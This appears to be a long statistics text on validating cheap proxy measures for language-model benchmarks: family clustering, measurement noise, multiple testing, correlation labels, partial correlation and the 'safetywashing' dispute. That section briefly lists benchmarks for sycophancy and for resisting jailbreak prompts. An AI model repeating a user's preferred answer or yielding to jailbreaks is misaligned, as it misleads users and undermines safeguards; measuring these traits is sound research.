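*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how similar the errors of related models are by giving 17 models that answer questions about images, from eight families, the same 20,001 questions and correlating their scores question by question. The average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, divided by their sum, give the shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the total variation that belong to each of 17 uncorrelated components. The effective dimension is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + ...), which was 2.86 for these models. It would be 17 if the models' scores were uncorrelated,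 because each share would be 1/17. Here the largest component accounts for 58% of the variation, so the effective dimension can be at most 1/0.58², or about 3.0.

It would be wrong to put 2.86 in place of n in Fisher's formula, and not only because n − 3 would be negative. Bugaud's figure describes how many independent votes the models cast on a question. Much of the similarity arises because some questions are hard for every model, which lowers all accuracies together and leaves the correlation between proxy and accuracy alone. What matters there is whether models from one family have similar proxy scores and also similar accuracies. If the families have m members each, and siblings correlate at a on the proxy and b on accuracy, the effective number of models is roughly

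n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ab )

when the proxy and accuracy are unrelated. Twelve models in four families of three, with a = b = 0.8, count for about 12/2.28 = 5.3 models.

A simple remedy is to average each family and treat it as one data point. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, did this for a proxy of a different target. In their experiment, three copies of a model answer a multiple-choice question and then debate it. The expensive measurement is the collapse rate, the share of initially correct majorities that end up wrong. The proxy is how often the model changes its answer when it gets a counterargument. They had 14 models, six of them from Qwen, and averaged these into seven families:

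| Family | Models | Proxy | Collapse rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.11 | 0.0 |
| Google | 2 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Phi | 1 | 0.47 | 10.2 |
| Qwen | 6 | 0.70 | 25.1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.77 | 8.5 |

Only the last three families are out of order. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so rho is 0.89. Of the 5,040 possible orderings, 31 give a rho at least that high, so the two-sided p-value is 62/5,040 = 0.012.

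Li and colleagues then left out one family at a time. Rho stayed between 0.83 and 1.00 for the family averages and never fell below 0.79 for the individual models. A bootstrap that resampled whole families gave an interval of 0.42 to 0.92 around the rho of 0.86 for the individual models. Bonett and Wright's formula, which treats the 14 models as independent, would give 0.54 to 0.96.

The correlation across family averages held up better in a rerun than the correlation across individual models. The four newest Qwen models had first run in a reasoning mode, and most of their responses had stopped before stating a final answer. Switching reasoning off lowered their collapse rates from between 22% and 48% to between 2% and 6%. Rho for the 14 individual models dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, while rho for the seven families rose slightly, to 0.93. Leaving out one Qwen model at a time had not revealed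 the problem, since rho stayed between 0.84 and 0.89 with the other affected models still in the set.

Averaging by family leaves only seven points, which gives a wide interval. It also requires deciding what counts as a family, although that choice made little difference here, since splitting Qwen into three generations gave a rho of 0.88 over nine groups. Family averages can't show whether the proxy correctly ranks models within a family, so a developer choosing between versions of one model needs a separate test within that family.

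### Noise in the scores

Noise in either score pulls the coefficient towards zero. How far depends on measurement reliability, the share of the variation in a score that is real difference between models. If the noise in the two scores is independent,

observed r = true r × √( reliability of proxy × reliability of accuracy )

With a true r of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed r would be 0.90 × √0.56 = 0.67 on average.

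Reliability depends on how much the models' true accuracies vary, as well as on the test. At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.05 points, so the noise has a variance of 4.2. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/104.2 = 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the reliability is 4/8.2 = 0.49. This calculation somewhat underestimates reliability when all models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together.

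Treating every answer as a separate observation is too optimistic if accuracy is meant to represent more than the kinds of question in the benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when each answer counted as a separate observation. But when they treated the subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the ranges of plausible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

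Dividing the observed r by the square root in the formula corrects for noise, and 0.67/0.748 returns 0.90. But the correction also widens the confidence interval. With eight models, Fisher's interval for 0.67 runs from −0.06 to 0.93. Dividing both ends by 0.748 gives −0.08 to 1.25, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1.

The reliabilities are also estimates, and the correction fails badly if one of them is estimated to be near zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier, separately for 100 classes of images. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni propose a more cautious approach, which is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, using their upper confidence limits in place of the estimates.

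In their simulations with a reliability of 0.2, this rule more than halved the squared error with 500 units, but with 20 units it made no correction in 94% of runs. Their units are mostly training examples, which are plentiful. For eight models with two measurements of each score, the rule makes a correction only when the estimated reliabilities are above about 0.62. The values of 0.8 and 0.7 would pass, but the rule corrects with their upper limits, 0.93 and 0.89, so it would raise the r of 0.67 only to 0.74.

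The correction also assumes that the noise in the proxy is independent of the noise in the accuracy, which is false if the proxy is a small subset of the full benchmark. A lucky guess on a shared question then raises both scores, so the observed r is too high even before the correction. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors added 0.15 to the estimate. Computing the proxy and the accuracy from separate questions or separate training runs avoids this problem.

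Correcting is safest when both reliabilities are high and well estimated, the errors are independent and there are many models. Someone who will use the noisy proxy as it is should correct only for the noise in accuracy. If the reliability of 0.7 belongs to accuracy, that gives 0.67/√0.7 = 0.80. The value of 0.90 applies only to a noiseless proxy, which nobody has. Whichever correction is used, the write-up should give the uncorrected value first.

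### Trying many proxies

Researchers often try several proxies and report the best one. With five models, a useless proxy reaches a rho of 0.80 or more in 8 of 120 orderings, or 6.7% of the time. If someone tries ten independent useless proxies, the chance that at least one gets there is

1 − (1 − 8/120)¹⁰ = 0.50

Ignoring the sign doubles the chance for each proxy and raises the total to 76%. The chance that one of the ten ranks all five models perfectly is 8%. Using ten models instead of five would reduce the 50% to about 4%.

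Variants count as tries as well: the same confidence score at several settings, loss on several collections of text, or a proxy with and without a logarithm. They usually resemble one another, so ten variants offer fewer chances than ten independent proxies. A permutation test can take this into account:

1. Shuffle the accuracies among the models, leaving all the proxy scores in place.
2. Compute the coefficient for every proxy and keep the highest.
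3. Repeat for all orderings, or for several thousand random ones.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this highest coefficient is at least as high as the winner's real one.

If the best of ten independent proxies has a rho of 0.80 on five models, the p-value would be about 0.50. A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tries, so ten tries lower it from 0.05 to 0.005. A perfect ranking of five models has a one-sided p-value of 1/120 = 0.008, so no result on five models could pass. A perfect ranking of six models would pass (1/720 = 0.001), but a single swapped pair would make it fail.

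The researcher should report how many proxies and variants they tried. Even better, they can retest the winning proxy on models that weren't used to choose it. A useless proxy has only a 6.7% chance of reaching 0.80 again on five new, unrelated models.

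## What weak, strong and no correlation mean

Researchers often describe a correlation coefficient as "weak", "moderate" or "strong". These labels usually come from published scales, and the same coefficient can get different labels on different scales.

The best-known scale comes from Jacob Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988). Teaching material such as statstutor's *Spearman's correlation*, which gives no source for its scale, uses five equal bands of 0.2. Medical papers often use cutoffs of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and usually credit them to *Correlation Coefficients*, a tutorial by Schober, Boer and Schwarte (2018). *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018) compares three more scales, from a psychology textbook by Dancey and Reidy (2007), the political science department at Quinnipiac University, and a 2003 article on medical statistics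 by Y. H. Chan.

In the table, each number is the point where a label starts. The sign of the coefficient doesn't matter.

| Scale | Labels | Label for 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 0.10 small, 0.30 medium, 0.50 large | large |
| Five equal bands | 0 very weak, 0.20 weak, 0.40 moderate, 0.60 strong, 0.80 very strong | moderate |
| Schober and colleagues | 0 negligible, 0.10 weak, 0.40 moderate, 0.70 strong, 0.90 very strong | moderate |
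| Dancey and Reidy | 0.1 weak, 0.4 moderate, 0.7 strong, 1 perfect | moderate |
| Quinnipiac | 0.1 negligible, 0.2 weak, 0.3 moderate, 0.4 strong, 0.7 very strong | strong |
| Chan | 0.1 poor, 0.3 fair, 0.6 moderate, 0.8 very strong | fair |

An r of 0.50 is therefore large, strong, moderate or fair depending on the scale, and a different scale can change the label on a whole set of results. Van Deventer, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *The start of sexual health curriculum development and evaluation at Stellenbosch University*, asked first-year medical students how confident they were in their knowledge and in their communication skills, and correlated the two for 37 clinical scenarios. The correlations ran from 0.40 to 0.62. All 37 are moderate on the medical scale printed under the results but would be strong on the Quinnipiac scale.

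### Cohen's warning, and the case for and against labels

Cohen's book is about choosing a sample size, which requires a guess at how large the effect will be. He recommended using his cutoffs for that guess "only when no better basis for estimating the ES [effect size] index is available." He wrote this about differences between averages and repeated the caution for correlations.

The numbers came from his own reading of behavioral science. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* calls this basis "an essentially qualitative impression". A medium correlation was one an observant person would notice without statistics. A large one was about as high as correlations usually get between two different psychological variables, such as IQ and school grades.

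Cohen adds that personality and social psychologists normally see correlations above 0.50 or 0.60 only in reliability coefficients, where both scores measure the same thing. A proxy for accuracy is closer to that case, so an r of 0.50 would be poor between a small benchmark and the large one it is meant to replace, even though it would be impressive between a personality test and job performance.

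Labels do give an outsider a rough idea of a result, and naming a scale in advance makes it harder for authors to call whatever they find "strong", which Akoglu says researchers tend to do. *Convergent validity of 12-item World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0)*, a study of people with neck pain, is open about its choice of scale. It says no thresholds are commonly recommended, uses the Quinnipiac scale because it has more levels, and repeats the analysis with Dancey and Reidy's.

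*What is Strong Correlation?* (Kozak, 2009) argues that such rules do more harm than good because they teach a schematic approach to statistics. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie, 2021) gives two examples of effects whose size labels don't match their practical importance. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding death from a heart attack was only 0.02, yet aspirin saved many lives. A reading program for schools in poor areas had a very large effect by Cohen's cutoffs but did not meaningfully improve the students' academic performance.

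Some researchers have tried to improve the cutoffs by fitting them to a particular field. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis as a Complement* (Greco, Guilera and colleagues, 2022) cites a collection of 708 correlations from psychology in which the median was 0.19 and fewer than 3% were above 0.50. Panzarella and colleagues discuss work by Hemphill, who sorted published correlations into thirds, so that anything above 0.3 counts as large. They object that a result can be larger than most others in its field and still have no practical value. They add that published effects tend to be inflated, because significant results are more likely to be published.

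If earlier proxies for a benchmark had a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, a new proxy's tau of 0.45 would be large for the field, but the proxy would still put more than a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order.

The strength of a correlation is also different from its statistical significance. In Akoglu's blood pressure data, correlations of 0.64 and 0.31 both have p-values below 0.0001, but he calls the second weak. With few models, even a strong correlation may not be significant. An r of 0.70 across eight models is strong on most of the scales above but just misses significance at the 0.05 level.

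### One scale cannot serve all three coefficients

Most of these scales were made for Pearson's r. They work about as well for Spearman's rho, but not for Kendall's tau, which is lower for the same relationship. For normally distributed data, the formulas from the first section give these values at some common cutoffs:

| r | rho | tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 53% |
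| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

On the scale with five equal bands, the relationship in the row for 0.80 is very strong by r, strong by rho (0.79) and moderate by tau (0.59). The formulas r = sin(π × tau/2) and r = 2 sin(π × rho/6) convert tau and rho back to r.

In *Benchmark²*, a study of benchmark quality, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 11 language models on 15 benchmarks and used tau to measure how well the rankings agree. Tau was 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and four other mathematics benchmarks. They call these correlations moderate, which can mislead a reader, because tau values in this range correspond to an r of about 0.83 to 0.90 and to between 81% and 86% of model pairs in the same order.

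"Moderate" is consistent with the study's own scale, which was made for tau and runs from 0.4 to 0.7 for a benchmark's average agreement with the others. Other papers label similar values differently. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), people and AI models ranked email subject lines written by 11 language models. Tau between pairs of AI judges was 0.62 to 0.71, which the paper calls good agreement. *Gold vs. Translation* reports a tau-b of 0.63 for one Swedish comparison and calls it low.

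The label is also less certain than it looks. Qian and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.39 to 0.88 for AIME 2024's average tau with the other four benchmarks. On their scale, that range includes low, moderate and high.

The conversion is only approximate when the data are not normal. Tau-b between AIME 2024 and the other four benchmarks is 0.50 to 0.69 when recomputed from the scores that Qian and colleagues print for the 11 models, somewhat lower than the published taus. The formula converts the recomputed values to an r of 0.70 to 0.88, but the actual r is 0.60 to 0.79.

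One model can account for a gap of this size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 53% on AIME 2024, against 37% for the next-best model, but ranks only fifth on MATH-500. Leaving this model out raises r between the two benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.85. It is therefore better to compute r directly when the scores are available and to use the formula only for papers that report just tau.

### What a claim of "no correlation" needs

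Suppose a proxy has an r of 0.30 across eight models, with a p-value far above 0.05. The 95% interval, computed as in the previous section, runs from −0.51 to 0.83, so the data are compatible with no relationship, with a good proxy and with one that tends to rank models backwards. This result therefore doesn't show that the proxy is uncorrelated with accuracy.

A non-significant result means little when the test had a small chance of reaching significance. This chance is the test's power. With eight models, the power is only about 25% if the true r is 0.50, and still only about 70% if the true r is 0.80.

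Psychologists have made this mistake too. Cohen describes a survey of 54 articles from 1984. Seven of them took a nonsignificant result as confirmation that there was no effect, even though their median power to detect a medium effect was 25%.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares its ranking of five models with four outside rankings and finds taus of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00. Five models make ten pairs, and the outside ranking with the highest tau agrees with the paper's on only three more pairs than the one with the lowest. The paper calls the values "descriptive rather than significant" and does not treat the tau of 0.00 as proof that the two rankings are unrelated.

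*SPENCE* (2026) looks for signs that language models have already seen the questions in benchmarks for writing database queries. It rewords each question in versions increasingly unlike the original, then correlates the rank of the rewording with the change in accuracy. Each data point is therefore a rewording rank, not a model. On three older benchmarks, tau is typically between −0.6 and −0.95, so accuracy drops as the wording moves further from the original. On the newer benchmark BIRD, tau is roughly −0.46 to −0.11 and most of the intervals include zero. The paper suggests that models are "largely insensitive" to the rewording on BIRD, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

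The results support a weaker relationship on BIRD than on the older benchmarks. But the values on BIRD are all negative, and a tau of −0.46 corresponds to an r of about −0.66. An interval that includes zero may also include large values.

### Four causes of a low coefficient

A low coefficient can mean that the proxy and accuracy are unrelated, but there are three other common causes.

The first is a relationship that rises and then falls. Suppose the proxy is the average length of a model's answers. Models with very short answers skip the reasoning, and models with very long ones get stuck repeating themselves:

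| Answer length (hundreds of words) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 62 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 62 | 50 |

All three coefficients are exactly 0, although length predicts accuracy perfectly in these invented data. r is 0.97 among the first four models and −0.97 among the last four. Switching from r to rho or tau helps when a curve levels off, but not when it reverses direction. statstutor shows a similar example, a perfect quadratic curve with a rho of 0.

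The second is a narrow range of models. Cohen notes that the slope of a regression line stays the same when the range of the data changes, but the correlation does not. Suppose r is 0.90 across a wide range of models, and a researcher then tests only models whose proxy scores are k times as spread out, measured by the standard deviation. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the new coefficient is

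k × r / √( 1 − r² + k²r² )

With a quarter of the original spread (k = 0.25), r drops from 0.90 to 0.46 even though the proxy has not changed, because the differences between the models are smaller compared with the scatter.

The third is noise in the scores, which pulls the coefficient towards zero, as the previous section explained. *BenchBrowser* (2026) shows how to check for one kind of noise. It compares how models rank on a benchmark with how they rank on a set of related questions retrieved from elsewhere. To find out whether a low tau could come from using too few questions, it runs two controls with the same number of questions as the retrieved set:

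1. It draws a random subset of the benchmark's own questions and computes tau between the subset's ranking and the full benchmark's.
2. It draws two random subsets and computes tau between them.

For most tasks, the rankings from these subsets were stable, so a shortage of questions could not explain the low agreement with the retrieved set. If the benchmark's own subsets had disagreed just as much, the low tau would have been weak evidence about the retrieved questions.

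| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The relationship rises and falls | Plot the models and look for an arch or a valley |
| The range of models is narrow | Add weaker and stronger models and see whether all the points follow one line |
| The scores are noisy | Compare rankings from two random halves of the test, and repeat the proxy measurement |
| There is no relationship | Rule out the other three, then test whether the correlation is close enough to zero |

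A low correlation caused by a narrow range or noise may still be a good reason to reject a proxy. If a team will only compare similar models using noisy scores, the low coefficient applies to its work. But the team should say that the proxy fails under these conditions, not that it is unrelated to accuracy.

### Testing against the smallest correlation that matters

No sample can show that a correlation is exactly zero. It can show that the correlation is too small to matter, once the researcher has decided what would matter. Greco and colleagues mention a method for this, called two one-sided tests (TOST), which is a form of equivalence testing. Applied to a proxy, it works as follows:

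1. Before the test, choose the smallest correlation that would make the proxy worth using, for example 0.50.
2. Test whether the true correlation is below 0.50.
3. Test whether it is above −0.50.
4. If both tests succeed at the 0.05 level, conclude that the correlation is smaller than 0.50 in either direction.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.50 and 0.50. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. For the r of 0.30 across eight models, the 90% interval runs from −0.40 to 0.78, so the test fails.

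The next table uses Fisher's interval to show how many models it takes. The middle column assumes the best case, an observed r of exactly 0. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of success when the true correlation is 0.

| Smallest correlation that matters | Models needed if observed r is 0 | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 32 |
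| 0.30 | 32 | 93 |
| 0.20 | 69 | 212 |

Few researchers have 93 independent models, so they usually can't show that a proxy has practically no correlation with accuracy. It is much easier to show that a proxy isn't good enough. If the proxy needs an r of at least 0.80 to be useful, the same eight models are enough to reject it, because the upper end of their interval is 0.78. This holds only if the researcher set the requirement beforehand.

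The smallest correlation that matters shouldn't come from a scale of labels. *Chapter 10 NHST and sample size*, from an online statistics course, warns against using Cohen's benchmarks to set it.

### Setting a threshold from the intended use

A threshold should follow from how much error the user can accept. The calculation depends on what the proxy is for.

If the purpose is to predict accuracy in percentage points, the relevant quantity is the typical size of the prediction error. For a straight-line prediction, this is about s × √(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the models' accuracies. With s = 10 points, the errors are:

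| r | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.7 |
| 0.70 | 7.1 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 |
| 0.98 | 2.0 |

Guessing the average accuracy for every model, without using the proxy, would give an error of 10 points. A "large" correlation of 0.50 reduces this error by only 13%. The company from the earlier section wants to know how much accuracy it would gain by paying more, so it might need predictions within about 2 points, which would require an r of 0.98. If its candidate models differed less, with a standard deviation of 4 points, an r of 0.87 would give the same error.

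For drawing up a shortlist, counting the models that rank near the top on both measures is more useful than any coefficient. *Gold vs. Translation* reports this count for the top three and the top five on the two benchmarks it compares. A team could require, for example, that at least four of the top five models be the same on both.

For choosing between two models, tau gives the error rate. Bowyer and colleagues note that the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − tau)/2. Limiting errors to one choice in ten requires a tau of at least 0.80, which corresponds to an r of about 0.95. An r of 0.70, which counts as strong on several of the scales, would mean about one wrong choice in four.

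Costs can determine how many wrong choices are acceptable. Suppose that using the proxy instead of the full test saves an amount S per comparison, and that a wrong choice costs C on average. If the full test would always find the better model, the proxy is worth using when (1 − tau)/2 × C is less than S, which means

tau > 1 − 2S/C

With a saving of $2,000 and a cost of $10,000 per wrong choice, tau must be above 0.60. If a wrong choice costs $50,000, it must be above 0.92. A proxy with a tau of 0.80 would be good enough in the first case but not in the second, whatever label it gets. (C is often lower than it first seems, because many wrong choices are between models that are almost equally good.)

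The estimate also has to be precise enough. With ten models, the approximate 95% interval for a tau of 0.80 is 0.52 to 0.93, so the true value could be below the 0.60 that the first case requires. With 20 models, the interval is 0.65 to 0.89, entirely above 0.60.

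## Why a high coefficient can still mislead

A proxy can meet a threshold like these on 20 models, with no outlier driving the result, and still fail in use, because the coefficient only measures how closely the proxy tracked accuracy in those models. It doesn't show why the two were related or whether they will be in other models.

### Larger and newer models score higher on nearly everything

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, correlated pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 and found a median rho of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models rank on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does.

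The correlation likely comes from a common cause. Models trained with more computing power, or released later, tend to be better at most things. Any metric that rises with computing power or release date will therefore correlate with accuracy, even if it has no closer connection to it.

A rho of 0.73 between a new proxy and accuracy is unimpressive if almost any other benchmark correlates with accuracy as strongly. The proxy and the other benchmarks have to be compared on the same models, because Epoch's pairs of benchmarks share different sets of models, sometimes only five. The range of release dates also matters. METR's test, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch notes that models released so far apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

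Model size is an even cheaper baseline. Here are eight invented models, two of each size:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Proxy score | 13 | 7 | 23 | 17 | 33 | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Accuracy (%) | 53 | 47 | 57 | 63 | 67 | 73 | 83 | 77 |

Pearson's r between the proxy and accuracy is 0.93, and Kendall's tau is 0.86. But the logarithm of the parameter count, which takes almost no computation, has an r of 0.97 with accuracy. The proxy ranks two of the four pairs of equal-sized models correctly (A-B and G-H) and the other two incorrectly, which is no better than chance.

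### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures what remains of a relationship after removing the part that a third variable accounts for:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts the proxy from the logarithm of size, and keep the residuals (the actual scores minus the predicted ones).
2. Do the same for accuracy.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

In the example, each fourfold increase in size adds 10 points to both measures. The residuals are 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, −3 for the proxy and 3, −3, −3, 3, −3, 3, 3, −3 for accuracy. Their products add up to 0, so the partial correlation controlling for size is 0.

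A formula gives the same result from the three ordinary coefficients. With x for the proxy, y for accuracy and z for the variable to control for,

partial r = ( r_xy − r_xz × r_yz ) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

Suppose a proxy correlates with accuracy at r = 0.80, and both correlate with model size at r = 0.85. The partial correlation between proxy and accuracy, controlling for size, is (0.80 − 0.7225)/0.2775 = 0.28. If the proxy's correlation with size were only 0.50, the partial correlation would be 0.82, because size would explain less of the relationship.

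In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) used a test that costs very little to run. They gave 205 models rows of identical items and measured how long a row each model could usually count exactly. This length correlated with scores on several public benchmarks. After they controlled for general capability, the correlation with METR's test of task length remained, but the correlations with knowledge and coding benchmarks were weak or were due only to general capability. They still present the link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis.

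*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same idea to test sets that differ from a model's training data. Models that do well on data resembling their training data tend to do well everywhere, so the paper first removes the part of each score that performance on such data predicts.

Partial correlations are very imprecise when there are few models. Controlling for a variable increases Fisher's standard error as much as losing one model would, so with k control variables the standard error is 1/√(n − 3 − k). For the eight models above, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0 runs from −0.75 to 0.75.

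Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran into this limit when they tested whether three benchmarks for the safety of AI agents predicted success on a set of retail tasks across 19 models. A combination of two knowledge tests had a rho of 0.60 with task success. After they controlled for that combination, none of the safety scores had a partial correlation larger than 0.23 in either direction. However, a test on 19 models has an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more. With eight models, the figure would be 0.89. Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the safety scores add nothing.

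Model size can also be an unreliable control variable, because developers often keep it secret. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, compares parameter counts with answer quality for 17 models, using estimates for the proprietary ones. Larger models tended to have fewer answers with a score of zero (rho = −0.69). Among the 14 models with published weights, no correlation with size was significant, so the result depends on three models whose sizes are estimates.

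A researcher can also control for too much. If the control variable is a benchmark very similar to the target, controlling for it removes most of the variation the proxy should track and leaves mainly noise. A proxy with a low partial correlation can also still be useful. One that tracks only size could help someone predict the accuracy of a model of unknown size, though not choose between two models of the same size.

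### The dispute over "safetywashing"

The best-known study of this kind asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. It accounted for 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score.
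3. They computed rho between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | rho with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
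| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average rho between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. They recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

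One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, objected that the coefficients describe past AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers may have put more safety work into them, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Someone could also lower the correlation by picking models with unusual amounts of safety training.

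One of the study's authors replied that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't prove a causal link, and that the method makes most sense within one class or family of models. This is a large concession, since the 26 models came from many families. The practical warning still holds despite the objection, because whatever caused the correlation, a buyer could learn little about these models from a high ETHICS score beyond what their capability scores already showed.

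### Tracking something else better than the target

A proxy can correlate with its target and correlate even more strongly with something its users don't want. *Safetywashing* includes a clear case, in which the target is calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Take three invented models that are equally confident in all their answers:

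| Model | Confidence | Share of right answers | Gap between the two | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| L | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| M | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

K is perfectly calibrated and M is overconfident, but M has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. The score is the sum of the squared calibration gap and p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. For M, these terms are 0.01 and 0.09. Across chat models on the knowledge test MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a direct measure of the calibration gap. The Brier score works for comparing calibration methods on one model, but differences between models mostly reflect accuracy.

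Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives an example with people as the data points. A simple statistical model predicted from admission test scores and college grades whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. Its predictions had these correlations:

| Outcome | Pearson's r with the predictions |
|---|---|
| First-year grades (the target) | 0.22 |
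| Final grades | 0.27 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.39 |
| Gender | 0.00 |

The predictions correlated more strongly with race than with the grades they were meant to predict, although race was not an input. Rho and tau gave the same result, so switching coefficients would not have removed the problem. Computing only the correlation with grades would not have revealed it.

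Coston argues that comparing correlations isn't enough and proposes a formal test. The test rescales the predictions separately for each outcome, ranks the outcomes for each student by how well the predictions fit them, and checks whether the unwanted outcome usually fits worse than the legitimate ones. The predictions fit race best for 91% of students.

That figure overstates the problem because 93% of the students were white. Even guessing "93% likely to be white" for everyone fits nearly every student better than an uncertain prediction about grades. A measure that doesn't depend on group sizes is more convincing. When a white and a non-white student are picked at random, the predictions rank the white student as more likely to be white 89% of the time. When one student has above-median first-year grades and the other doesn't, the predictions rank the student with the higher grades first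 only 63% of the time.

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly partly because they are scored the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the rankings. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they then regressed each pair's correlation on whether the two benchmarks claim to measure the same concept and whether they share a scoring method.

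When benchmarks were split into only two scoring methods, grading by a language model and everything else, sharing a method had a coefficient of 0.53 and sharing a concept had −0.06. With three methods, the coefficients were 0.28 and 0.14. The size of the effect therefore depends on how one classifies the methods, but sharing a method mattered more than sharing a concept both times.

When the same language model judges both the proxy and the target, its biases can inflate the correlation. If it gives higher scores to long answers, models that write at length will do well on both measures, even if they are no more accurate. Grading a sample of the target answers in another way, by people or against an answer key, shows how much of the correlation remains.

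Desai and colleagues also found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

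A researcher can make the same comparison for a proxy by listing what else could drive it, such as answer length, release date or the judge's taste, and computing the proxy's correlation with each on the same models. If any of these factors has a higher coefficient than accuracy does, the proxy's correlation with accuracy is not enough to justify using it. With few models, the difference between two coefficients needs its own confidence interval, as in the earlier comparison of two proxies.

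### Choosing among similar models

The formula in the previous section showed how a narrower range of models lowers r. Researchers often test a proxy on models of very different quality and then use it on models of similar quality.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* measured how much its restriction to close pairs (described earlier) lowers tau for metrics used in place of human ratings of summaries.

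| Metric and dataset | tau, all pairs | tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Two systems are "close" if their ROUGE-1 scores differ by at most half a point, which was also the average improvement that papers on new summarization systems reported. The field's most popular metric was therefore hardly better than chance at telling which of two systems was better when their scores differed by the usual amount.

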